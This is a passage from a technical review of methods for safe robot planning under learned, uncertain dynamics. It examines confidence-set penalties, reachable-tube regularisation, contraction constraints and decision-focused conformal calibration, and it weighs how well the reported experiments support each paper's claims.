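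Several exploratory plans may be feasible, so SEELS picks the one with the highest total of

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\left(1+\phi_i^\top\Lambda_{i,t}^{-1}\phi_i\right)$$

over its steps. This is the information that one observation is expected to give about the unknown dynamics, and it is largest where the model's epistemic uncertainty is largest.

If the starting assumption, A2 and A3 all hold, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the robot satisfies every constraint for the whole task. It also always has an exploratory plan, because staying in the safe set counts as one. The robot can reach the goal only if a safe plan to it eventually becomes feasible. If an obstacle blocks the only route, the robot keeps exploring near its starting point.

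The size of the initial confidence set determines how much exploration the robot needs. In the spacecraft simulation, the mass with payload is between 25 and 60 kg, and the thrusters push with at most 0.15 N. If the payload is centred and the spacecraft pushes at full force for ten 3-second steps, it travels about 2.4 m at the lowest mass and 1.0 m at the highest. A planner that considers the whole range needs 1.4 m of free space for this uncertainty alone. If exploration narrows the mass to between 40 and 45 kg, the uncertainty after the same push falls to 0.17 m.

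A large uncertainty set also restricts exploration. Using a third of the force reduces the initial uncertainty from 1.4 m to 0.47 m, which may fit between the obstacles, but a gentler push provides less information about the mass. In *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability*, Li, Tang and Azizan (2026) make the general point that a robot's safety guarantees in a given physical state may depend on what it believes about its task.

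If the uncertainty set is too small, the planner accepts a direct route to the goal, and the robot skips the exploration that would have corrected its model. Reaching the goal faster is therefore a benefit only if the set still contains the true dynamics.

### The simulated robot arm

The first simulation is a three-link arm that has to move its tip past two spherical obstacles. Lew and colleagues trained the model on arms whose links weighed between 1.75 and 2.25 kg, with both of their penalties in the loss. They then simulated one light arm and one heavy arm, using the value of $\beta$ from Theorem 1 without hand-tuning. Each arm explored twice and then reached the goal without violating a constraint. For comparison, they used a planner that allowed for random disturbances but treated the model's mean weights as correct. With this planner, the arm went straight for the goal, violated constraints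 and did not reach the goal.

Two successful runs show that the method can work, but they are too few to estimate a success rate, and neither has a matching run without the penalties. The light arm's links weighed 1.85 kg, and Lew and colleagues note that a lighter arm would have left the safe set within a second. The starting assumption therefore failed for some arms in the range they trained on.

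### 250 simulated spacecraft problems

In the second, much larger simulation, a spacecraft moves in a plane with an unknown payload that changes its mass and rotational inertia and shifts its centre of mass by up to 7.5 cm in each direction. Lew and colleagues ran 250 random problems over four obstacle layouts for each setting. A run counts as a success only if the planner finds a feasible plan at every stage and the spacecraft satisfies all constraints and reaches the goal.

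The experiments compared SEELS with two baselines. One was the planner that treats the mean weights as correct. The other replaced ALPaCA's learned features with 128 random Fourier features, which are waves of random frequency and phase, and calibrated the prior over their weights to satisfy A3. All the SEELS results below come from a model trained with the scaling-factor penalty.

| Method | Explorations per run, low noise | Success, low noise | Explorations per run, high noise | Runs with a collision, high noise | Success, high noise |
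| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SEELS, $\delta = 0.1$ | 2.3 | 93.2% | 2.4 | 7.6% | 90.0% |
| SEELS, $\delta = 0.2$ | 2.4 | 93.6% | 2.3 | 8.4% | 89.6% |
| SEELS, $\delta = 0.5$ | 2.2 | 93.2% | 2.0 | 12.4% | 82.8% |
| Mean weights only | 0 | 19.6% | 0 | 41.2% | 37.2% |
| Random features, $\delta = 0.1$ | 1.0 | 59.6% | 1.0 | 16.0% | 54.4% |

Lew and colleagues conclude that SEELS meets its guarantee of $1-\delta$ throughout. At $\delta = 0.1$ and high noise, though, the 95% confidence interval is 90.0% plus or minus 3.7 points, so the true rate could be slightly below the required 90%. (Their text also gives success rates of 93.2%, 90.5% and 88.8% for the three values of $\delta$, which match neither set of results in their tables.)

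At $\delta = 0.5$ the guarantee is only 50%, but the spacecraft succeeded far more often. The formula for $\beta$ helps explain this. Raising $\delta$ from 0.1 to 0.5 reduces the initial $\beta$ by only about a tenth, because $\delta$ enters the formula through a logarithm and a chi-squared quantile. Lowering the eigenvalue ratio from 25 to 1 would reduce it by almost three quarters. So if training produces badly proportioned priors, the penalty can shrink the set much more than the user's choice of $\delta$ can.

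Exploration counts are a poor measure of quality because a model with a small but wrong confidence set can explore little and look efficient. The random-feature baseline, for example, explored once per run, less than half as often as SEELS at $\delta = 0.1$, but succeeded in fewer than 60% of runs. Lew and colleagues attribute its failures to substantial violations of A2, since random features could not represent the dynamics well enough for predictions many steps ahead.

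### The comparison with and without the penalty

Lew and colleagues repeated the high-noise simulation with a model trained without the scaling-factor penalty. They present the results only as a graph. They report that the penalised model reached the goal faster on average and still satisfied the constraints with at least the required probability. They conclude that the penalised model still met A2 and A3.

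The evidence doesn't fully support that conclusion, because success in this simulation depends on much more than whether the confidence set contains the truth. SEELS cannot compute the reachable tube of a neural network exactly, so it simulates up to 2,500 combinations of weights and disturbances drawn from their allowed sets and takes the smallest convex region around the resulting states. The sample may miss the extreme cases, so the spacecraft can collide even when the confidence set contains the truth. Lew and colleagues suspect that this caused most of the failures at low noise, where the success rate hardly changed with $\delta$.

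Other parts of the planner add safety beyond what the confidence set provides. To keep clear of obstacles, SEELS encloses the sampled states in a box and then the box in an ellipsoid. For a robot moving in a plane, this ellipsoid extends at least 1.4 times as far along each axis as the furthest sampled position. The extra margin could prevent a collision when the true dynamics lie outside the confidence set. A spacecraft with a wrong model may also succeed simply because no obstacle is near its path.

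The number of trials also limits the comparison. With 250 runs per model and success rates near 90%, the uncertainty in the difference between two models is about five percentage points if the runs are independent, so a modest loss of safety could easily go unnoticed. The payload and obstacles vary between runs, but Lew and colleagues describe no repeated training, so some of the difference may come from chance in how each network trained.

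The simulated payloads may also have made A3 unusually easy to satisfy. In the equations of motion, the unknown part of each velocity component is a weighted sum of only four quantities: the two force components, the torque and the square of the rotation rate. Payloads therefore differ in at most four weights per state component, whereas the model has 32 features and A3 uses a chi-squared quantile for 32 weights. If the network learned exactly these four quantities and the prior matched how much their weights vary, the squared distance in A3 would average $4\sigma^2$, while A3 allows about $54\sigma^2$. The penalty could then narrow the prior somewhat without violating A3. If all 32 weights varied between systems, the average would be $32\sigma^2$, leaving much less room to narrow the prior.

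So the faster arrival may well be a real gain in this simulation, even if the penalty merely narrowed the prior. Checking this would require the eigenvalue ratios, the values of $\beta$ and the coverage of both models. Lew and colleagues report none of these, nor the strength $\alpha_{\mathrm{reg}}$ they chose.

Lew and colleagues also claim that their two regularisers improve online adaptation, meaning how well the model learns while the robot operates. The time to reach the goal is indirect evidence for this, because it depends on both the initial uncertainty set and how quickly the set shrinks. A direct test would compare prediction errors and set sizes after each exploration. The evidence for the orthogonality penalty is even weaker, because they report no test of it on its own.

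### Why a penalty on the determinant ratio did not help

Lew and colleagues saw no improvement when they also penalised the determinant ratio in $\beta$, though they give no figures. Their explanation is that the bounds are most conservative before the robot has learned anything, when the ratio is still 1 and a penalty cannot reduce it.

The formula supports this. If exploration raises the precision a hundredfold in four directions, the noise term in the spacecraft simulation grows from $3.1\sigma$ to $5.3\sigma$. This increase is far smaller than what a badly proportioned prior can add at the start.

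Another likely reason is that a penalty on the determinant ratio discourages useful features. Lew and colleagues interpret this ratio as the amount of information the model has gathered, and a model that learns quickly from its observations has a large ratio. The penalty could therefore reduce $\beta$ slightly while making the whole confidence set shrink more slowly.

### The test on a physical spacecraft platform

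The hardware test used a robot of about 16 kg that floats on air bearings over a granite table and moves with eight gas thrusters. Lew and colleagues trained its model in simulation with both penalties, varying the mass from 8 to 40 kg and adding a random sideways force to represent the table's tilt. They set $\delta$ to 0.1. Unlike in the simulations, a feedback controller kept the robot close to the centre of its planned tube, which reduces the uncertainty the planner has to allow for.

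In the run described in detail, there was no safe plan to the goal at first. The robot first explored with almost no thrust, which was enough to learn about the tilt, because larger forces would have widened the reachable sets and violated the constraints. In two further explorations it used more thrust and learned about its mass and inertia, then reached the goal safely. A planner that treated the mean weights as exact hit obstacles despite the feedback controller.

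Lew and colleagues report that SEELS worked repeatedly with several obstacle layouts, including in a test where the robot grasped a payload. In two tests, the robot also went on to a second destination without exploring again. They don't give the number of hardware runs or a success rate. The tests show that the confidence sets were small enough to plan with on a real robot, but they include no model trained without the penalties, so it is unknown whether the penalty was needed for this.

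Some runs failed because noisy measurements and differences between simulation and reality made the model adapt incorrectly, with large swings in its weights. In others, the optimiser found no feasible plan, or the gas tanks were too empty to produce the planned forces. The robot then kept exploring within its safe set. One remedy Lew and colleagues suggest for incorrect adaptation is a larger $\sigma$, which slows the model's learning. Its confidence set would then also shrink more slowly, which works against the purpose of the penalty.

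### The penalty in a learned barrier function

A different group, Hashimoto, Hashimoto and colleagues (2023), used the penalty on a model of obstacles in *Bayesian Meta-Learning on Control Barrier Functions with Data from On-Board Sensors*. Their vehicle's dynamics are known exactly, but its surroundings are not. It measures obstacle surfaces with a laser scanner.

A control barrier function $h(x)$ is positive in safe states, zero at the boundary of the safe set and negative outside it. The controller may choose only actions that satisfy

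$$\dot h(x) \ge -\alpha(h(x))$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes and $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0)=0$. Hashimoto and colleagues use $\alpha(h)=h$. If $h$ is the distance to an obstacle in metres, a vehicle 2 m away may approach at up to 2 m/s, and a vehicle 0.5 m away at up to 0.5 m/s. At the surface it may not approach at all. For many robots this condition is linear in the action, so a computer can find a safe action much faster than it can solve an MPC problem.

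Hashimoto and colleagues use ALPaCA to predict the distance function of an obstacle from a few measured points. The hidden parameters are now the obstacle's shape and position. The controller uses a cautious lower bound on the distance:

$$h^b = \bar h - \beta\sqrt{\phi^\top\Lambda^{-1}\phi}$$

Here $\bar h$ is the mean prediction, and $\beta$ has the same formula as in Theorem 1. If the second term is 0.3 m, the vehicle must treat a predicted distance of 0.5 m as 0.2 m. A smaller $\beta$ shrinks the margin around every obstacle, so the vehicle can pass closer and approach faster.

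An appendix proposes adding the trace penalty to the loss and states that a weight of $10^{-9}$ "reasonably reduces the conservativeness of the bounds", but it gives no numbers comparing models with and without the penalty. The main results compare ALPaCA with a Gaussian process. Across six environments and three intervals between model updates, the ALPaCA controller had the lower cumulative squared distance from the goal in 14 of 18 cases. The Gaussian process differs from ALPaCA in its features, training data and bounds, so this comparison doesn't show what effect the penalty had.

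The penalty may have been strong despite its tiny weight, because its effect depends on the scale of the precision matrices. With 32 features, as in this study, the penalty is negligible, about $10^{-6}$, if every eigenvalue of both matrices is 1. If every eigenvalue is 0.01, it is about 100 and could dominate the training loss. The appendix also does not mention the cap on $\lambda_{\max}(\Lambda_0)$ that the derivation needs. A second group found the penalty easy to apply and judged it helpful, but their reuse of it is very weak evidence that the narrower bounds remained valid.

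In *Model-Assisted Probabilistic Safe Adaptive Control With Meta-Bayesian Learning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) combine a similar Bayesian last-layer model with a barrier function. They prove that their controller is safe if $\beta$, the multiplier on the model's predicted standard deviation, is large enough. But they call the value given by the formula for $\beta$ too conservative in practice and instead use 1.96, the usual multiplier for a 95% interval. Lew and colleagues, by contrast, describe their own values of $\beta$ as practically usable. The two groups worked on different systems, so the disagreement does not show that the penalty made Lew and colleagues' values usable.

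The penalty could not have closed this gap. For Wang and colleagues' simplest model, which has ten features, the formula still requires a multiplier of about 6.7 before any data, with $\delta_i = 0.05$ and an ideal eigenvalue ratio of 1. That is more than three times the 1.96 they used. They also fixed the prior covariance during training, so the penalty would have had little to act on. With a multiplier of 1.96, their controller guided a simulated point around obstacles almost as efficiently as a controller with perfect knowledge of the dynamics, but their safety proof does not apply at that value.

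## A penalty on the width of the predicted reachable tube

The scaling factor matters to a planner only because it affects the reachable tube, so a training penalty could act directly on the tube's width. Shen and Chou trained neural networks this way in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026). They wrote DiffReach, a program that computes guaranteed tubes fast enough to use during training, and DiffReach-Robotics, which adds methods for training and planning. Their regularised networks had much narrower tubes than ordinary networks and predicted almost as accurately. But the guarantee applies to the learned network rather than to the robot, and they do not report how often the narrower tubes contained the true path.

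Whereas Lew and colleagues treat the robot's hidden parameters as uncertain, Shen and Chou use a single learned network and treat the starting state as uncertain. The true starting state may lie anywhere in a box that extends $\epsilon$ on either side of the estimate along every state variable. They intend this box to represent sensing errors, modelling errors and disturbances, but they apply it only at the start of the plan, and every later step follows the network exactly.

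### Pushing a box of states through a network

A computer cannot run the network from every state in the box, and a random sample may miss the extremes. DiffReach therefore computes an over-approximation, a set guaranteed to contain every state the network could predict, and possibly others.

The simplest way to bound the reachable tube is interval arithmetic, which replaces every number with a range. Suppose an input $x$ lies between −1 and 1, two units of a network each output $x$, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0, but interval arithmetic gives a range from −2 to 2 because it treats the two outputs as if they could vary independently.

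A Taylor model keeps track of this dependence. It consists of a polynomial and an interval that bounds the polynomial's error. DiffReach mostly uses a linear polynomial:

$$F(z) = c + Az + I$$

Here $z$ is the deviation of the starting state from the centre of its box, $c$ is a constant, and the matrix $A$ describes how each predicted variable depends on each starting variable. The interval $I$ covers everything the linear part leaves out. In the subtraction example, both units have the formula $x$, so their difference is exactly 0.

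Nonlinear units make the interval $I$ grow. A ReLU, a common unit, outputs its input if the input is positive and 0 otherwise. No straight line matches this function between −1 and 1. An existing method, CROWN, encloses a network's output between two linear functions. DiffReach requires both to have the same slope, so that the result is still a linear formula plus an interval. For a single ReLU, the lines $0.5x$ and $0.5x + 0.5$ work, giving $0.5x$ plus an interval from 0 to 0.5. This allows outputs from −0.5 to 1, but the true outputs run only from 0 to 1, so the computed range is 1.5 times as wide as the true one.

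In a network with many layers, CROWN works backwards from the output, so its bounds account for how later layers use each unit. Shen and Chou note that this often gives much tighter bounds than working forwards one layer at a time.

Repeated time steps add further excess width. Suppose the dynamics turn a square set of states by 45 degrees at every step. The smallest upright box around the turned square is 1.41 times as wide as the original. If a program replaces the set with this box after every turn, the box is 16 times as wide after eight turns, although the true set is back where it started. *Robustness Analysis of Continuous-Depth Neural Networks* (Neubauer, 2023) describes this "wrapping effect" as inherent in symbolic methods. The linear part of a Taylor model avoids it because a rotation only changes $A$. But the interval $I$ is a box, so its excess can still compound.

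Cutting the starting box into pieces and bounding each piece separately reduces the excess. In the ReLU example, a cut at 0 makes the bounds exact because the function is a straight line on each side. When Shen and Chou cut a starting box into eight pieces, the computed volume fell from 91.9 to 27.6 and the computing time rose from 2.1 to 4.8 milliseconds. The network and its true predictions stayed the same, so all the removed volume was over-approximation.

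Cutting does not always help this much. In a simulation of an arm with ten joints, the computed range for the horizontal position of its tip was 1.75 times as wide as the range reached from 100,000 sampled starting states. Cutting into 512 pieces reduced this ratio only to 1.53.

DiffReach also handles models that predict rates of change rather than the next state. It divides time into short steps, approximates the motion in each step with a polynomial, and starts with a trial interval for the remaining error. It then substitutes both into the equation of motion. If the resulting error fits inside the trial interval, that interval is a valid bound. Otherwise, DiffReach widens it and repeats the check. If a neural network controls the robot, DiffReach alternates between bounding the controller's command and bounding the motion while that command stays constant.

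Computing the tube has to be fast because training repeats it for every example in every round. With a randomly initialised network, DiffReach was about 100 times faster than a version of CROWN that bounds all time steps jointly, and its tubes were only slightly wider.

### The loss and the training schedule

For a dynamics model that predicts the next state, Shen and Chou minimise the following loss over $M$ recorded episodes of $T$ steps:

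$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{MT}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t\left\|x_t^m-\hat x_t^m\right\|^2 + \frac{\lambda}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\log\left(1+V_m\right)$$

The first term is the prediction error. The network receives only the first true state $x_0^m$ and the recorded actions, and computes each prediction $\hat x_t^m$ from the previous one. The weights $w_t$ increase over time to emphasise accuracy late in the episode. In the second term, $V_m$ is the sum of the tube's widths over all steps and state variables, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty's strength.

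The logarithm limits the influence of very wide tubes. Halving $V_m$ lowers the penalty by about 0.7, whether from 1,000 to 500 or from 100 to 50. However, the sum combines widths in different units, such as those for an object's position and angle, so the choice of units affects which variable the penalty shrinks most.

Early in training, long tubes can be so wide that the penalty gives poor guidance. If every step doubles the width, a tube is 1,024 times as wide as the starting box after ten steps, but only twice as wide after one. Shen and Chou therefore start with one-step predictions and gradually lengthen the horizon to its target. Over the same period, they reduce the radius $\epsilon$ of the starting box to the desired value. They state that this schedule stabilises training, but report no comparison without it.

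The optimiser can lower the penalty by making the network easier to bound. For example, a ReLU whose input stays positive throughout the box is linear there and adds nothing to $I$. This removes over-approximation without changing the range of states that the network predicts.

The optimiser can also narrow the range itself by making the predictions less sensitive to the starting state. This is legitimate only if the robot is that insensitive. The penalty depends only on the total width, so it favours both changes equally. Other researchers use regularisers that do roughly the opposite for actions, raising a model's sensitivity to them.

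### A narrow tube that loses the truth

Shen and Chou state that their guarantees are "with respect to the learned dynamics". They suggest adding calibrated bounds on model error, for example from conformal prediction, but do not describe an experiment that does this.

As a simple example that is not from the paper, suppose a system has one state variable, and each step multiplies any deviation from the planned path by 1.05. A learned model multiplies it by 0.95. The model's one-step error is only a tenth of the deviation, but the error compounds over the plan.

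| Set after ten steps | Width relative to the starting set |
| --- | --- |
| States the system can really reach | 1.63 |
| Tube computed from the learned model | 0.60 |
| Learned model plus a constant bound on its error | 1.84 |
| Learned model plus an error bound of a tenth of the deviation | 1.63 |

The computed tube describes the learned model exactly, but it covers only 37% of the width that the system can reach, so a planner would treat the rest as unreachable.

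Adding the model's error to the tube restores coverage but removes the apparent gain. The largest one-step error in the ten steps is 0.155 times the radius of the starting set. If the planner allows for an error of this size at every step, the final tube is 1.84 times as wide as the starting set, which is wider than a perfect model's tube. If it instead uses the exact bound of a tenth of the deviation, the growth factor becomes 0.95 + 0.10 = 1.05, and the tube is exactly as wide as the perfect model's.

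The training data determine how easily the penalty can cause this error. Suppose the starting box is 0.1 wide, the data contain no noise, and all the weights $w_t$ are 1. Replacing the correct factor of 1.05 with 0.95 lowers the penalty by $0.275\lambda$. If the recorded starting states typically deviate by 0.05, the change raises the prediction error by only 0.001, so the wrong model has the lower total loss whenever $\lambda$ exceeds 0.0036. If they deviate by 0.5, this threshold rises to 0.36. Data that cluster around a single path therefore do little to prevent the error, because they contain little information about whether deviations grow or shrink. Shen and Chou do not give the value of $\lambda$ that they used.

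Over-approximation can hide the same error. If loose bounds made the tube three times as wide as the learned model's own range, it would reach 1.80 and still contain the truth. If training cut that ratio to 1.2, the tube would shrink to 0.72. It would then describe the model more accurately but no longer contain the true states. An engineer should therefore recheck coverage even if the penalty removes only over-approximation.

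Sometimes the right spread can be calculated from the system's known equations. *Neural Abstractions* (Abate, Edwards and Giacobbe) trains a neural network to approximate a known dynamical model and computes a certified bound on the approximation error. A safety proof for the network that accounts for this error also holds for the original model. But the method needs the original equations, which a robot that must learn its dynamics does not have.

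### Tests on pushing and flight

Shen and Chou tested the penalty on two tasks, pushing an object and flying a quadrotor. In the pushing task, a robot moves a T-shaped object with a small cylinder. The state consists of the object's position and angle and the cylinder's position, and the action is the cylinder's velocity. For this task, they trained a controller and two dynamics models, one that predicts the next state and one that predicts rates of change. For the quadrotor, they trained a controller and one dynamics model.

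A controller that corrects deviations better narrows the tube by keeping the robot closer to its path. Training a dynamics model to narrow the tube changes only the prediction. The quadrotor controller's tubes are also based on known equations of motion, while the pushing controller's are based on a learned model.

Shen and Chou trained networks with and without the penalty and computed tubes for each network from 1,000 random starting boxes. The penalty made the tubes substantially narrower and made prediction and tracking only slightly worse. They show these results in graphs, without a table of the errors or volumes.

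To estimate how narrow a valid tube could be, the researchers simulated 64 starting states from each box with the true dynamics. At every step, the volume of the smallest axis-aligned box around the 64 resulting states gave a lower bound on the volume of a valid tube. The regularised networks' tubes were much closer to this bound than the ordinary networks' tubes.

This is a better test than comparing widths alone, because it uses the true dynamics. If a tube's volume were smaller than the sampled volume, the tube must have missed some true states. But a tube with a larger volume can still miss some. For example, a tube that measures 2 m by 1 m at some step has a third more area than a set of true states spread over 1 m by 1.5 m, but it does not contain them all. A larger tube can also miss true states if its predicted centre is wrong.

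The sampled box also underestimates the true spread. On average, 64 uniformly drawn points span 97% of the range along one variable, so their box over the five state variables of the pushing task has 86% of the starting volume. The underestimate can grow once the dynamics mix the variables, because a random sample rarely includes the corner of the starting box that leads to an extreme state.

Shen and Chou also sampled states from the computed tubes and plotted them beside true trajectories, and the two overlapped closely. This is their most direct evidence that the tubes are in the right place, but it does not replace a count of how many true trajectories stayed inside their tubes, which they could have made with the same simulations.

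Another quadrotor test used predictions five times as long as those in the main test. The table gives the median ratio of the computed volume to the volume found by dense sampling.

| Length of the prediction | Learned dynamics model | Controller | Controller, with the starting box cut into eight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1× | 1.32 | 1.86 | 1.92 |
| 2× | 1.32 | 2.16 | 2.98 |
| 3× | 1.88 | 3.83 | 3.83 |
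| 4× | 1.89 | 3.87 | 3.04 |
| 5× | 1.89 | 18.62 | 6.24 |

The learned dynamics model's tubes remained fairly tight. Its state is the quadrotor's position in three dimensions, so a volume ratio of 1.89 corresponds to about 24% extra width along each axis if the excess is spread evenly. In the example with factors of 0.95 and 1.05, the ratio would be 0.37 after ten steps. The measured ratios are therefore good evidence that the model did not lose this much sensitivity in the typical case. Because they are medians, a minority of tubes could still have been too small.

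The choice of state also makes this an easy case. In free flight, moving the starting position by 10 cm moves the whole path by 10 cm if everything else stays the same, so the correct spread in position stays constant. The model leaves out the quadrotor's current velocity and tilt, which also affect where it goes next. A tube that starts from a box of positions cannot account for their effect, however accurately DiffReach computes the tube.

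The controller's ratios make its tubes look tighter than they were, because Shen and Chou calculated the medians only from tubes with finite volume. Without cutting the starting box, the bounds became infinite for 42% of the trajectories. Cutting the box along the quadrotor's three orientation angles reduced this to 24%. More of the difficult trajectories then counted towards the median, which may explain why cutting appears to make the ratio worse at twice the original length. The table does not include networks trained without the penalty, so it does not show how much the penalty tightened the tubes.

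Pushing is a harder test of sensitivity because contact is abrupt. A cylinder that would pass just beside the object may instead hit and turn it if it starts a few millimetres closer. The true spread can therefore grow suddenly, and a network with smooth, insensitive predictions would fail to predict this. Shen and Chou list dynamics with frequent contact among the remaining challenges for their method.

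### Planning with the narrower tubes

Shen and Chou's planner samples many sequences of actions, computes a tube for each, and chooses the sequence with the lowest score. The score is the task cost plus a penalty if the tube enters an unsafe region or is too large. The planner can then adjust the best sequence by following the gradient of this score. Because a violation only adds to the score, the planner always returns a plan, though that plan may violate a constraint. A tube that is too wide therefore leads to a poor choice of actions rather than an infeasible problem.

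The experiments compared three combinations: tube-aware planning with regularised models, ordinary planning that ignores the tubes with regularised models, and the same ordinary planning with models trained without the penalty. Each combination was tested with no, small and large disturbances. The object in the pushing task had to avoid an unsafe area, and the quadrotor had to avoid a sphere.

All three combinations performed similarly with small disturbances or none. This suggests that tube-aware planning with regularised models was not badly over-conservative, since excessive caution should have reduced its success in calm conditions. With large disturbances, this combination succeeded more often than the other two. Ordinary planning with unregularised models got much worse, especially for the quadrotor. In one of its pushing runs, the planner placed the cylinder too close to the object,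 touched it by accident and could not recover.

Comparing the two sets of runs with ordinary planning isolates the effect of the penalty when the planner ignores tubes, and comparing the two sets with regularised models isolates the effect of planning with tubes. But Shen and Chou did not test tube-aware planning with unregularised models, which is needed to measure over-conservatism. If that combination had performed badly, wide tubes would have been the likely cause, and the penalty would have fixed a real problem. If it had performed as well as tube-aware planning with regularised models, the planner would not have needed narrower tubes.

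Shen and Chou also ran the planner on a real Kuka robot arm for the pushing task. It produced about ten plans a second, or five with the gradient adjustment, which shows that the tubes can be computed fast enough for real-time control. However, they describe the hardware test as qualitative and give no success rate.

### Contraction-based regularisation

Singh and colleagues addressed the same problem earlier by requiring that some feedback controller be able to keep their learned quadrotor model on its path. They observed that planning against a very uncertain model can lead to overly conservative strategies.

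Contraction theory, which they used to express this constraint, studies whether neighbouring trajectories approach each other. Let $\delta$ be a tiny deviation from a path, and measure its squared size as

$$V = \delta^\top M(x)\,\delta$$

where $M(x)$ is a positive definite matrix that depends on the state $x$. The learned system satisfies the constraint if some feedback can always make $V$ shrink at a chosen minimum rate. If this holds for every tiny deviation, it also holds for large ones, because one can join two distant trajectories by a chain of neighbouring ones.

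Unlike the tube penalty, the constraint allows for feedback. In the example with one state variable, a controller could correct every deviation by a tenth of its size. The deviation would then be multiplied by 1.05 − 0.10 = 0.95. The true system therefore satisfies the constraint, and so can a model that keeps the correct factor of 1.05. The penalty that Shen and Chou apply to dynamics models holds the actions fixed, so it favours a smaller factor even when the robot's controller could easily correct the deviation.

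Singh and colleagues learned $M$ together with the dynamics. Their algorithm alternates between the two, improving one while holding the other fixed. It enforces the constraint only at a finite set of states, 2,426 in their simulations. Most of these states need no measurements of how the quadrotor moved, so the constraint can shape the model where the quadrotor has collected no data.

In simulation, they planned 120 flights to a hover with each model and then tried to follow the plans. With 100 training points, the quadrotor followed every plan from the constrained model without losing control. Ridge regression had nearly the same validation error (0.380, compared with 0.342 for the constrained model), but many of its plans led to a loss of control. A fit with almost no regularisation had by far the lowest validation error, 0.072, but it also produced many plans the quadrotor could not follow.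 One-step prediction error is therefore a poor guide to how a model will perform in planning. The small loss of accuracy that Shen and Chou report is more informative because they measured it over many steps, but it too is an average over recorded paths and may reveal little about deviations from them.

The constraint helped most when the robot had little data. On the real quadrotor, the constrained model was far better than ridge regression when trained on 150 points, but the two performed about equally with 1,000 points. Typical tracking error at 1,000 points was 0.165 m with the constraint and 0.148 m with ridge regression. Singh and colleagues also warn that the constraint could bias the model if no controller can stabilise the true system everywhere. The planner would then rely on corrections that the robot cannot make.

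## Training the set for the decision and restoring its coverage

Lew and colleagues' penalty on the scaling factor and Shen and Chou's penalty on tube width both favour a smaller set, even where its size doesn't affect the plan. *End-to-End Conformal Calibration for Optimization Under Uncertainty* (Yeh, Christianson and colleagues, 2025) replaces the size penalty with the loss from the decision made using the set. A conformal step during training stops the model from reducing that loss by shrinking the set everywhere, and a second conformal step after training sets the final coverage.

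The experiments covered battery trading and investment. These are prediction and optimisation problems rather than robot dynamics learned in closed loop, and the difference matters for the guarantee.

### The smallest set can be the wrong one

The robot from the earlier example has 0.2 m of free space on each side of a gap. If a dot marks its predicted position, we can draw vertical lines 0.2 m to the left and right of the dot, and the robot hits a wall if its centre crosses either line. We assume that the position errors sideways and along the direction of travel are independent and Gaussian, each with a standard deviation of 0.1 m.

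The smallest region that contains the true position 90% of the time is a circle of radius 0.215 m around the dot. It crosses both lines, so the planner rejects the gap. A rectangle 0.33 m wide and 0.8 m long, with its long side pointing through the gap, also contains the true position 90% of the time. Its area is 1.8 times that of the circle, but it reaches only 0.165 m to each side of the dot, so the planner accepts the gap.

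A loss based on the decision would favour the rectangle, even though a penalty on area would favour the circle. But a set trained for one task may be a poor choice for another. If the robot also had to stop just short of a ledge beyond the gap, the rectangle's extra length could make the plan infeasible.

*Decision-Relevant Forecast Calibration for Predictive Control* (Preciado, 2026) gives a similar result for forecasts. If the predicted utility of a plan is a weighted sum of the forecast quantities, forecast errors at right angles to the weights do not change the plan's expected utility. In one example, a controller pushes a state towards a target before a random disturbance moves it, and loses utility equal to the squared distance from the target. An error in the forecast mean of the disturbance has no effect on the predicted utility if the push alone would land exactly on the target,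 but changes it by the full size of the error if the push would land 0.5 units short. The directions that matter therefore depend on the action, so a planner that compares many actions needs a set that is accurate in every direction that matters for any of them.

### From a score to a decision

The method of Yeh and colleagues starts with a neural network that gives a score $s(x,y)$ to every possible outcome $y$, given an input $x$ such as recent prices and a weather forecast. The uncertainty set contains every outcome whose score is at most $q$:

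$$\Omega(x) = \{\,y : s(x,y) \le q\,\}$$

The network determines the shape of the set, and $q$ determines its size. For an ellipsoid, the network predicts a centre $\mu$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, and the score is $(y-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(y-\mu)$. For a box, it predicts lower and upper limits for each component of $y$. A partially input-convex neural network, whose output is convex in $y$ but can depend on $x$ in any way, gives more general convex sets. *Learning Polyhedral Conformal Sets for Robust Optimization* (2026) takes a related approach and optimises the shape of flat-sided sets for a given decision problem.

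The conformal radius $q$ is the usual quantile of scores on calibration data. The planner then chooses the decision $a$ with the lowest worst-case cost over the set:

$$a^*(x) = \arg\min_a \max_{y\in\Omega(x)} f(x,y,a)$$

To make this problem solvable, Yeh and colleagues assume a cost of the form

$$f(x,y,a) = y^\top F a + \tilde f(x,a)$$

where $F$ is a known matrix and $\tilde f$ is convex in $a$. The decision may also have to satisfy convex constraints, but these cannot depend on the unknown outcome. For an ellipsoid, the worst-case cost then has a formula:

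$$\mu^\top F a + \sqrt{q\; a^\top F^\top \Sigma F a} + \tilde f(x,a)$$

The square root is half the ellipsoid's width in the direction $Fa$, multiplied by the length of $Fa$. The set's width in other directions does not affect this decision's worst-case cost.

The training loss is the cost $f(x,y,a^*(x))$ at the outcome that actually occurred, averaged over the data. The planner uses the worst case over the set only to choose the decision $a^*(x)$. The average cost rises if the set is too wide, because the decision is too cautious, or if it is too narrow in an important direction, because the decision doesn't guard against some bad outcomes.

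Gradient descent requires the gradient of this cost with respect to the network's weights, which affect the decision through the set's shape and radius. Because the robust problem is convex, its solution satisfies a known set of equations, the optimality conditions. Differentiating these equations shows how the decision changes when the set changes slightly. The radius is easier to differentiate because it equals the score of one calibration point, so its gradient is that score's gradient unless two scores tie. Each training batch therefore has one part that sets the radius and another that measures the cost of the resulting decisions.

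The conformal step removes the easiest way for the network to become overconfident. If the network halves all its standard deviations without predicting any better, every ellipsoid score quadruples, so $q$ also quadruples and the set stays the same. The larger radius would likewise undo the overconfidence that the penalty $\lambda\log\sigma$ caused earlier. The network can therefore gain only by improving its predictions or by changing where and in which directions the set is wide.

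After training, an engineer freezes the network and recomputes the radius $q$ on calibration data not used in training. The radius from the last training batch would typically be too small, because the network's errors tend to be smaller on the data it was fitted to than on new data.

### Batteries and portfolios

In the battery problem, the outcome is the next day's hourly electricity prices, and the decision is when to charge and discharge. The cost is the money spent on electricity minus the money earned, plus terms that discourage hard use of the battery. The price data are real.

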